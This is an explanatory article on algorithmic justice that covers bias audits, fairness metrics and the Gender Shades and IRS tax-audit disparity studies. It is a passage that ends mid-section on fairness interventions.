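# Algorithmic justice: bias audits, fairness interventions and the dispute over whether they reduce harm

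## What algorithmic justice means and how bias is measured

Algorithmic justice is the effort to prevent and remedy the harm that automated decision systems do to disadvantaged groups. These systems are software that scores, ranks or sorts people so that someone can act on the result. An employer may use one to choose whom to interview, a lender to set an interest rate, a court to decide whom to release before trial, and a welfare office to pick which claims to investigate. People who use the term care about how accurate these systems are for different groups and about who holds power over them, including who chose to install them, who may inspect them, and what a person can do after a wrong decision.

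Most practical work on algorithmic justice uses two tools. A bias audit checks whether a system's outputs or errors differ between groups, judged against a stated standard. A fairness intervention changes the system's data, training, thresholds, target or use to reduce unequal treatment or harm. Researchers, campaigners and governments disagree about whether either tool helps the affected group, meaning the people who are subject to the system's decisions and bear its errors.

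### Where the term comes from

As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini worked with facial analysis software that struggled to detect her face but detected her lighter-skinned classmates' faces without trouble. According to the Algorithmic Justice League, which she later founded, the software immediately recognised a face she had drawn on her palm, and she finished the project wearing a white mask. On her MIT Media Lab project page, *Algorithmic Justice League*, she called the force behind such systems the "coded gaze". She launched the League in 2016 to combine research with art and campaigning. Her study Gender Shades, written with Timnit Gebru, measured large accuracy gaps by gender and skin type in commercial face analysis products.

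The Algorithmic Justice League's idea of justice includes much more than accuracy. Its policy statement asks that people know when a system is evaluating them, that they can freely choose whether to take part and refuse without penalty, and that independent third parties monitor the system for as long as it runs. If a system wrongly denies someone a welfare cheque, that person should have an easy way to report the error and should receive the money with interest. The League would also ban some uses outright, including government surveillance and the selection of targets for lethal force. It argues that better data and code can make a face recognition system more accurate, and therefore more effective for mass surveillance.

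Concern about algorithmic bias is older than the term "algorithmic justice". Abeba Birhane, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces it to Joseph Weizenbaum, who worked on an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s and argued that computerised banking let large institutions entrench their existing hierarchies. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights recounts in *Reflections on Civil Rights and Our AI Future* that in 2014, before the Algorithmic Justice League existed, it joined over a dozen other groups in publishing Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law now uses the term as a slogan in its campaign for a federal bill, writing on its *AI Civil Rights Act* page that "Algorithmic justice is the next frontier of equal protection". The bill would forbid AI-driven discrimination in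 housing, work, credit and other areas, and would require independent audits before and after a company deploys a high-impact system.

In *Racism In, Racism Out*, a primer for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Chung treats algorithmic justice as a policy goal. The harms Chung describes are mostly older forms of discrimination now carried out by algorithms, such as redlining, the refusal of credit to whole neighbourhoods on racial grounds. Chung discusses a University of California, Berkeley study in which algorithmic mortgage lenders discriminated 40 percent less in pricing than face-to-face lenders, and not at all in accepting or rejecting applications. Chung acknowledges the improvement but sets a stricter standard of no discrimination at all, or even active correction for inequities in society. The same finding can count as success or failure depending on the comparison, and this recurs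 in almost every argument about audits.

The phrase reached regulators through Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, a speech at UCLA, Slaughter (2020) still spoke of "economic justice", with equal opportunity as its cornerstone. A year and a half later, a long article with the same title (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021) used "algorithmic justice" for the aim of a possible FTC rule that would require transparency, fairness and accountability. Companies would have to audit their systems regularly and give redress for wrong decisions. The article also describes a harsher remedy from January 2021, when the FTC required the photo company Everalbum to delete both improperly obtained data and the face recognition models it had developed with users'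 photos. Slaughter wrote in her own name, not the Commission's, but others picked up the phrase. *Algorithmic Auditing* (Goodman and Trehu, 2023) cites it when suggesting that audits may lay the groundwork for enforcing consumer protection law.

### Justice, fairness and accountability

Justice has no settled meaning. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, 2026) sets out six rival conceptions from Western political philosophy and applies them to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. If a just distribution is whatever a free market produces, the system would put a price on liberty instead of predicting crime, much as bail already does. If people are owed things according to need, the designer would start from what detention takes away, such as a job, a home and family ties. The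 Algorithmic Justice League's usage is closest to what Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka call social justice, on which marginalised groups should be able to voice their own needs and have them met.

Algorithmic fairness is a narrower idea than algorithmic justice. It is a measurable property of a system. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how the field began with statistical constraints, such as equal rates of favourable predictions across groups. Most of these constraints compare groups. Others compare individuals and require that similar people get similar results, so someone has to decide what makes two people similar. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that if the measure of similarity reflects past privilege, this kind of fairness can reproduce past unfairness.

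*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) proposes that a fairness metric captures how far a system deviates from some theory of just distribution, and that practitioners should not take a passing score as proof of justice. *Just AI Governance* treats fairness as necessary but not sufficient for justice. People who reject group comparisons altogether would not accept that it is necessary.

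*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) uses a definition of accountability from the study of government. An agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can demand information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. Under this definition, an agent that must disclose information but cannot be sanctioned is not accountable. Kun's example is Magna Carta, under which 25 elected barons could confront the English king with an offence and use force if he gave no redress.

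A system can easily meet one of the three standards of fairness, accountability and justice without meeting the others. For example, a welfare office might use a fraud score that makes errors at the same rate for every ethnic group, but give claimants no way to find out that the score exists or appeal against it. The score would be fair by that measure, but the office would be unaccountable. A good appeals process would make the office accountable, though a campaigner might still say that nobody should score poor families for fraud at all.

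### From paired testers to bias audits

Bias audits developed from experiments on human prejudice. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Balakrishnan, 2022) summarises a history by Briana Vecchione, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, which traces the earliest audits to activist research of the 1940s and 1950s. Before American law protected civil rights, communities ran their own studies, with support from researchers, to make discrimination visible. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, starts later, with the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, which pioneered formal audit studies in the 1970s to learn how minority home buyers and renters fared.

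One way to measure bias is to send out two people who match in everything except the trait being tested. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman recruited 38 testers, all aged 28 to 32 and with similar schooling, and sent them in pairs to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. The testers wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan later replaced testers with fictitious résumés, identical except for a white-sounding or Black-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks, an advantage equal to about eight extra years of experience. Résumé studies were cheap and easy to repeat, and a 2016 survey listed 30 field experiments from 15 countries.

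These studies also had limits, and algorithm audits inherited some of them. A résumé study covers one step in hiring and leaves out who saw the advertisement and what happened at the interview. A name may signal class as well as race. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy add that the studies lost something when researchers no longer needed affected communities to take part.

Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014 that researchers apply the audit method to software. According to Kun, their designs ranged from reading the code to sending real or simulated users through a system and recording the results. Many bias audits now measure something different from the older experiments. In a résumé study, researchers change the name, keep everything else the same, and check whether the decision changes. An audit that compares real groups doesn't control for other differences between them. It measures,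 for example, whether women get fewer interviews than men, for whatever reason. A model could make no use of names and still fail the group comparison because it rewards unbroken careers, or it could penalise certain names and still pass because some other feature offsets the penalty.

Who carries out the audit also matters. In a first-party audit, the system's maker or user examines its own product. In a second-party audit, they pay a contractor to do it; Goodman and Trehu mention KPMG and Deloitte among the firms selling this service. In a third-party audit, the work is done by independent outsiders such as academics, journalists or campaigners, though in everyday usage people often call any outside contractor a third party. The maker can inspect the code and training data but has an interest in a clean result. Outsiders don't have that interest, but they often see only the system's outputs.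 The Lawyers' Committee maintains that internal checks are not enough.

### The measures

All the common measures can be written with the same notation. A is a person's group, Y is the actual result (1 if the predicted outcome occurs, 0 if not), Ŷ is the system's yes-or-no decision, and R is the score behind that decision. P(X | Z) is the probability of X among the cases where Z holds. The textbook chapter *Classification*, also by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the standard formulas for the error rates, and Ferrara gives the usual definitions of the two parity conditions.

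- The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome: SR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), where Ŷ = 1 is the favourable decision.
- The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group: IR(a) = SR(a) / SR(max).
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system wrongly flags as having it: FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0).
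- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses: FNR = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1).
- Demographic parity, or statistical parity, holds when every group has the same rate of positive decisions: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
- Equalised odds holds when every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.
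- Calibration holds when a given score means the same probability of the outcome in every group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r.

Error rates are easy to misread. Suppose a model screens 1,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, and flags 150, of which 70 are fraudulent. It has missed 30 of the 100 fraudulent claims, a false negative rate of 30%. It has also flagged 80 of the 900 honest claims, a false positive rate of about 9%, and those 80 make up more than half of the claims it flagged. The system therefore looks better or worse depending on which figure an auditor reports. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, measures of fairness can also conflict with one another.

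Bias measures also differ in the data they require. An auditor can calculate selection rates from the decisions and each person's group, but error rates and calibration also require actual outcomes. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, which is a practical reason for hiring audits to rely on the impact ratio, a comparison of selection rates between groups.

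Sometimes auditors don't even know which group each person belongs to. Slaughter and colleagues describe a US rule that generally bars lenders from recording an applicant's race or sex for credit other than mortgages. Lenders may collect this data to test their own compliance, but hardly any do. Slaughter and colleagues guess that lenders fear the data would support claims of bias against them. Lenders who do test themselves often estimate race from surnames and addresses, so every later figure depends partly on guesswork.

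### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice that harms a protected group without adequate justification can be unlawful, whatever the intent. The résumé experiments test for something close to disparate treatment, while a comparison of selection rates provides evidence of disparate impact.

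Deleting the protected trait from the data does not reliably prevent either, because a model can infer the trait from the data that remains. In *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to Pinterest, which once had a small correlation with being female in the United States. The correlation was far too small to reveal anyone's gender, but a full browsing history holds many such clues, and together they can reveal it with good accuracy. Slaughter and colleagues describe a similar problem at Amazon, where engineers trained a hiring model on résumés from a mostly male applicant pool. Despite the engineers' efforts, the model kept finding and reproducing the male pattern, and Amazon abandoned it before deployment.

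A model can also treat groups unequally while producing equal outcomes. In a thesis, Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel in the totals. Ferrara proposes testing for this by training a second model to predict people's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If the predictions are more accurate than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, even if their selection rates match.

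A disparate impact claim in employment runs in three steps:

1. The worker or applicant shows that a particular practice causes a substantial disparity for a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different practice or model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity, which the employer has refused to adopt.

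Slaughter and colleagues set out much the same structure for credit. The US government has since turned against the doctrine, but the steps still help explain what a bias audit can contribute in law. Group comparisons supply evidence for the first step, but they don't show whether the screening test predicts good work or whether a better test was available.

### A worked example

The first step usually relies on the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. Analysts usually want the gap to be statistically significant as well. Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe that many computer scientists and practitioners who try to build fair models cite the rule as a measure of compliance with anti-discrimination law, even though it is only a rule of thumb.

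Take an employer whose software screens 1,200 applicants from two groups.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Group B | 200 | 76 | 38% |

The impact ratio for group B is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, below the line of 0.8. To see whether chance could explain the gap, pool the two groups. Overall the software selected 576 of 1,200 people, so p = 0.48. The test statistic is

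z = (0.50 − 0.38) / √[0.48 × 0.52 × (1/1,000 + 1/200)] = 0.12 / 0.0387 ≈ 3.1.

By convention, a value above 1.96 counts as significant. If the software gave both groups the same chance, a gap this wide would appear in about two of every thousand such rounds. The gap meets both tests for adverse impact, so the employer would have to justify the screen.

Small changes to the example can make the two tests disagree. If the software had selected 80 people from group B instead of 76, the ratio would be exactly 0.8 and the employer would pass the four-fifths rule, but the z statistic would still be about 2.6. If the selection rates stayed at their original values but the applicant pool were a quarter of the size, with 125 of 250 selected from group A and 19 of 50 from group B, the ratio would still be 0.76, but z would fall to about 1.5 and an auditor could not rule out chance. A very large employer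 can get the opposite result. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.9, well above the threshold, while z is about 7.

Ferrara objects to fixed thresholds in general because they raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. The problem gets worse when an auditor looks at combinations such as older Black women, because the samples are smaller. Ferrara's thesis proposes a test that adapts to the size of the group and identifies when there are too few data to support a finding of unfairness. That may well be the case for an employer with 50 applicants from a minority group, so passing an audit would be weak evidence that its hiring is fair.

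### Four positions and five questions

Supporters of outside audits argue that independent measurement exposes biased systems that their makers would otherwise keep selling. Other researchers try to make the systems themselves fairer by changing their data, training or thresholds. Structural critics reply that a bias audit misses the injustice, because a system can pass every group comparison and still be used for surveillance or exclusion. Opponents of group comparisons argue that fairness means applying the same rules to every individual, so unequal group outcomes do not by themselves show that anyone was wronged.

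Five questions divide them:

- Which measure of fairness should an audit use?
- Do audits find the discrimination that occurs?
- Do laws that require audits change what employers and vendors do?
- Do fairness fixes leave affected groups better off?
- Who decides whether anyone should use a given system at all?

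## The case for outside audits that expose biased systems

The best-known advocates of outside audits are Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji and the design researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock, who have all worked with the Algorithmic Justice League. They argue that companies fix the faults that outsiders measure and publish, but are slow to fix the rest. They therefore want audits by third parties who can examine a system properly and publish the results with the company's name.

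One argument for outside audits is that internal auditors work for the company they audit. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point out that a firm selling policing software serves the police who buy it, while the people being policed may want something different. Internal auditors also tend to pick problems that are easy to measure and fix, and their employer can stop them from publishing. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked their criticism of large language models.

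### Gender Shades

The advocates' main example is an audit of software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. None of the three firms reported accuracy on the existing test sets for this task, which would have revealed little anyway. In one, a US government benchmark, dark-skinned women made up 4.4% of the subjects, so a product could misclassify every one of them and still be 95% accurate.

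Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which have many women in parliament and populations at opposite ends of the skin colour range. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of appearances.

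Percentage of faces misclassified, 2017:

| | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Dark-skinned women made up 21% of the benchmark but at least 61% of each product's errors. The overall figures look tolerable despite this. Comparing only men with women, or only lighter with darker faces, would therefore have understated the problem.

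One possible explanation was poor photography, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper pictures than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African photographs alone, which were consistent in lighting and pose and included 91 lighter and 346 darker faces. The pattern held, and every mistake Microsoft's product made on this subset was on a dark-skinned woman. This doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors, and Buolamwini and Gebru allow that face shape, or ways of presenting as a woman that were rare in the training data, may have been responsible.

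### What the named companies did

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini re-examined the same products to see whether publishing the original audit had changed anything. That audit had followed a procedure much like the one security researchers use to disclose software flaws. Each company received the results on 19 December 2017, without the other firms' names, and had until February to respond before the findings and names became public. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors at once mattered because a firm that did nothing would look bad beside one that acted.

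IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the benchmark again and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups on which it performed worst and best.

| | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
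|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies also became more accurate overall, so they did not close the gap by making the software worse for white men. Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as those the named companies started with.

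This is good evidence that the audit prompted the fixes, though it falls short of an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The benchmark was still private, but the first paper gave enough detail for a company to rebuild it, so the new versions might have done less well on other faces. IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.5% for dark-skinned women, but the re-test found 17%, largely because IBM had counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. Without the re-test, the public would have had only IBM's figure.

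To get more varied training data for the repairs, IBM assembled a dataset of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to that use.

### How face recognition performs now

Those results are now dated, and they concerned guessing a person's sex, whereas police and border agencies use face recognition, which matches a face to an identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests hundreds of face recognition algorithms. According to Raji and colleagues, its regular vendor test did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after Gender Shades appeared.

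Face recognition is now very accurate under good conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the best algorithm as of 30 March 2026 missed one in 500 true matches when comparing two mugshots, with its threshold set to wrongly match one pair of strangers in a million.

Large differences between groups remain, mostly in false positives, where an algorithm matches two different people. In NIST data from March 2025, the ten best face recognition algorithms wrongly matched West Africans about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans on average, and women 4.6 times as often as men. The most accurate algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 50 among West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that such differences appear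 even with excellent photographs and can arise when the training data includes too few people from a group.

The exact ratios are uncertain because figures for small groups are noisy, and ratios between them are even noisier. Cameras and labelling errors may also vary by country. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the company sees racial differences of about a factor of 1.5. But NIST's demographic tests use fairly good photographs, and some evidence suggests that the gaps widen on harder images such as surveillance footage.

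When a system searches a whole database, groups with more people in the database offer more chances for a false match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) highlights one result in which East Asian women triggered false alarms about 200 times as often as Eastern European women, and another in which West African women did so about 19 times as often. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian as Eastern European women, which can explain only a small part of the first gap. It held fewer West African women than Eastern European women, which should have made the second gap smaller.

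Companies can reduce these gaps, but only some have. The Federation of American Scientists followed eight leading companies that had each submitted at least four versions to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed their gaps by region of birth, sex and age, SenseTime's widened, and the others had mixed records. The same chief scientist said that NIST's evaluations had helped the company find and reduce differences between racial groups. That supports the advocates' view, but some gaps grew even though NIST publishes every company's results by name.

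### A bias audit of tax audits

The most thorough example outside face recognition is a study of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, which uses software to help choose which tax returns to examine. The software does not use race, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The team included Treasury economists as well as university researchers, and it could not have done the work without government records. The Miami Herald reported that it analysed more than 148 million returns and 780,000 audits from 2014.

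Tax returns don't ask about race, so the team, like the lenders who test themselves, worked from estimates: a probability, based on names and geography, that each taxpayer was Black. To allow for errors, it reported a range from two calculations:

- The first counts each person partly in both groups. Someone with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This understates the gap if, among people with the same probability, those who really are Black face more audits.
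- The second fits a straight line to audit rates against probability, then compares the line's value at 0 with its value at 1. This overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, a higher estimated probability goes with more audits.

If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two results.

Much of the disparity came from audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims and received 43% of the audits, so a Black claimant was about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant.

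Elzayn and colleagues then simulated other ways of choosing returns to audit. In the 2023 version of the paper, they found that selecting returns to recover the most underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Those rates rose when the selection rule was designed to avoid audits that turn up nothing, to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, or to limit the number of more complex EITC returns. In the published version, they attribute much of the disparity among EITC claimants to the priority that the IRS gave to overclaimed credits. They calculate that if the IRS audited just as many EITC claimants but targeted total underreported tax, it would audit a smaller share of Black taxpayers and detect more noncompliance. Each audit would cost more, because more audits would examine business income and fewer would check whether a child qualifies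 as a dependant.

Daniel Werfel, the IRS commissioner at the time, acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. By September, the IRS (2023) had confirmed the general findings in its own work and made a first round of changes to how it selected EITC cases. In ABC News' *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*, from May 2024, Werfel said the agency had acted "to dramatically reduce the number of those audits" and changed its selection criteria.

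It is less clear whether the disparity among EITC claimants has shrunk. Fewer EITC audits would narrow the gap between Black taxpayers and the rest of the population, but Black claimants could still make up the same share of those audited unless the new method selects claimants differently. A Treasury Department advisory group wrote in its *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) that it could not tell from the available data whether the changes would work. The agency's inspector general, TIGTA, confirmed the cut in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) but found that the IRS still had to define its process for reducing the racial disparity.

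### Rules for auditors

Advocates want laws and institutions that would make such audits routine. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini set out a programme in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the people who do this work. They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved in algorithm audits or closely related work, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey, and interviewed ten industry leaders. They make six recommendations:

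1. The law should require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards.
2. Operators should tell people when an algorithm is helping to decide something about them.
3. The law should require disclosure of the key findings, so that other experts can review them.
4. Audits should take account of harm in the real world, with standard ways to report incidents and respond to them.
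5. Auditors should directly involve the people whom a system is most likely to harm.
6. Some formal process should evaluate auditors and perhaps accredit them.

The survey is good evidence of what practitioners want but weaker evidence that the recommendations would work, because auditors stand to gain from compulsory audits.

*Outsider Oversight* looks for that evidence in older kinds of inspection, such as financial auditing, pollution checks and nursing home visits. Its clearest finding comes from a two-year randomised trial, in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. Car owners who can choose their own emissions tester tend to pick lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. The evidence on requiring firms to change auditors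 regularly is more mixed, because an auditor who stays also learns how the firm works.

Raji and colleagues see the same weakness in audits of algorithms. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. The audit covered documents about a single assessment and included no independent test of the company's data or models. HireVue required readers to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. The proposal behind New York City's law on hiring software called for an independent auditor but did not specify who would choose or vet one.

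Auditors without a contract face legal risk. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising system. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it. Researchers who collect data from websites have also had to worry about US anti-hacking law. In every other audit system Raji and colleagues surveyed, auditors had some right to see confidential information.

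They therefore suggest a national system for reporting harmful incidents, to help decide what to audit first, and an oversight board for auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. A board for algorithm audits could set standards, discipline auditors, make them rotate between clients and forbid them from selling other services to the firms they audit. A regulator or a central fund could pay the auditors. Raji and colleagues also advise auditors to ask narrower questions than "Is there bias?", such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of housing law. These lessons rest on analogy, because nobody has run the pollution trial with algorithms, where the auditor's task is often less well defined than measuring what comes out of a chimney.

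### How much access is enough?

Supporters of independent audits disagree about what an auditor needs to see. Gender Shades was a black-box audit, in which the auditor sends inputs to a system and studies the outputs. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should also be able to inspect a model's internal workings, training data and documentation, and the developer's own test results.

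In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe, ORCAA founder Cathy O'Neil rejects all five objections that Casper and colleagues raise to black-box methods. They warn that such methods can miss strange inputs that lead to bad behaviour. O'Neil would use all the historical records available, which reveal how the system treated real people. They object that a black-box auditor can't examine a system's components separately and offers little help with repairs. O'Neil replies that the auditor's job is to establish whether something is wrong, and that an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. They point out that a system can pass a test for discrimination while reasoning badly. O'Neil accepts this as long as the system consistently passes a whole battery of tests. They also consider black-box explanations of a model unreliable, which O'Neil attributes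 to explanations of algorithms being "almost always nonsense".

O'Neil's case is strongest for a system that makes the same kind of decision many times and keeps good records. It is weaker for a new system or a general-purpose model that people use in unrecorded ways. O'Neil's method also needs more access than the term "outside audit" suggests, because companies or regulators supply the historical records. Buolamwini and Gebru had no such records.

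The tax study counts against O'Neil's view that finding the cause is someone else's job. Audit records were enough to reveal the disparity, but the IRS could have answered that its software ignored race and followed the evidence of noncompliance. Elzayn and colleagues simulated other selection rules and showed that the disparity depended on what the agency chose to look for, and that a different target would have recovered more tax.

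### Organisations with little reputation to lose

One objection is that publicity works only on organisations that care what the public thinks. Microsoft and IBM have famous brands and many customers who can go elsewhere, and both later stopped selling face recognition to the police. Clearview AI, which sells mainly to law enforcement, resisted scrutiny and advertised its product as "100% accurate" across demographic groups under a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, an example of what critics call audit-washing. Many employers and landlords who use screening software never face public pressure over it, because the people they reject don't know the software exists.

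British policing is a harder case for outside audits. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that in September 2024 police chiefs learned that the facial recognition tool used to search the national database of custody photographs was biased. The National Physical Laboratory, which had tested the tool for the government, found that it suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change a month later.

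The public learned of the bias in December 2025. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported that, at one setting, the laboratory had measured false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

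This audit was competent and had full access, but it stayed private and the fix it prompted lasted about a month, which partly supports the advocates of outside audits. After the findings were published, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to review how forces use face recognition, but it kept the old system running while it prepared a replacement it had already bought. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that the new algorithm can search accurately with no significant variation between groups at some settings. But it treats later changes to those settings as operational policy for the police, who had already undone one such fix.

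Advocates reply that this is why they want audits backed by law. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted and searched innocent customers, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. The consequences went beyond damage to its reputation when the Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

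## The case for building fairness into the system

Many computer scientists, some software vendors and several prominent economists want organisations to deal with bias before a system reaches the public. They think developers should test a model on each group, look for a fairer version and correct the model before release. They accept that software can discriminate, but they argue that the managers, judges and loan officers it replaces discriminate too, and that people are harder to examine and change.

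The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has studied bias in both people and algorithms. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares two of his studies. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand spent months faxing job applications and waiting for employers to call back, and the results showed that employers discriminated on average but not which ones did. In the later study, his team could test a health-risk algorithm by running patients' records through it. Developers can also update software, whereas training people to overcome implicit bias has a modest effect at best.

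Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turn this into an argument about legal proof in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why one candidate seemed better than another. With a model, an investigator can change one detail of an application and see whether the score changes.

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which builds the screener from past data. Nobody can tell what a complex screener will do by reading its code, but people make the important choices when they set up the trainer: which outcome to predict, which information to include and which past cases to learn from. If a firm's software picks salespeople by predicted revenue, a court can see that revenue was the goal and ask whether that was reasonable. An investigator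 may also find that a gap between groups comes from outside the system, such as from one group having gone to worse schools.

This works only if someone keeps the records, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store a system's components, including its training data, and make them available for testing. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Mullainathan adds that the United States lacks the necessary regulation and would need a well-funded agency with trained auditors.

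They also expect disadvantaged groups to gain from better predictions, even if nobody adjusts the system for fairness. In earlier work on bail decisions in New York, Kleinberg and other researchers calculated that using an algorithm to identify high-risk defendants could reduce the number of people jailed by 42% with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people made up nine in ten of those in jail, so they would have benefited most. A real court would get this result only if judges followed the algorithm.

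### Four ways to change a model

**Changing the data.** A developer can give some past cases more weight. Suppose an employer's records cover 100 men, of whom it rated 60 as good workers, and 100 women, of whom it rated 30 as good. A standard formula gives each person of group a with rating y the weight

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

Each well-rated woman then counts as 1.5 people and each well-rated man as 0.75, so the model learns from data in which 45% of both sexes are good workers. This makes sense if the old ratings were biased, but it teaches the model something false if they were accurate. A developer can also adjust the values of individual variables so that they differ less between groups. Ferrara notes that the corrected data works with almost any kind of model, but that the changes may destroy useful patterns and offer little guarantee about the final accuracy.

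**Adding a constraint to training.** Ordinary training looks for the settings, θ, that make a model's average error as small as possible. Constrained training also limits the gap between groups:

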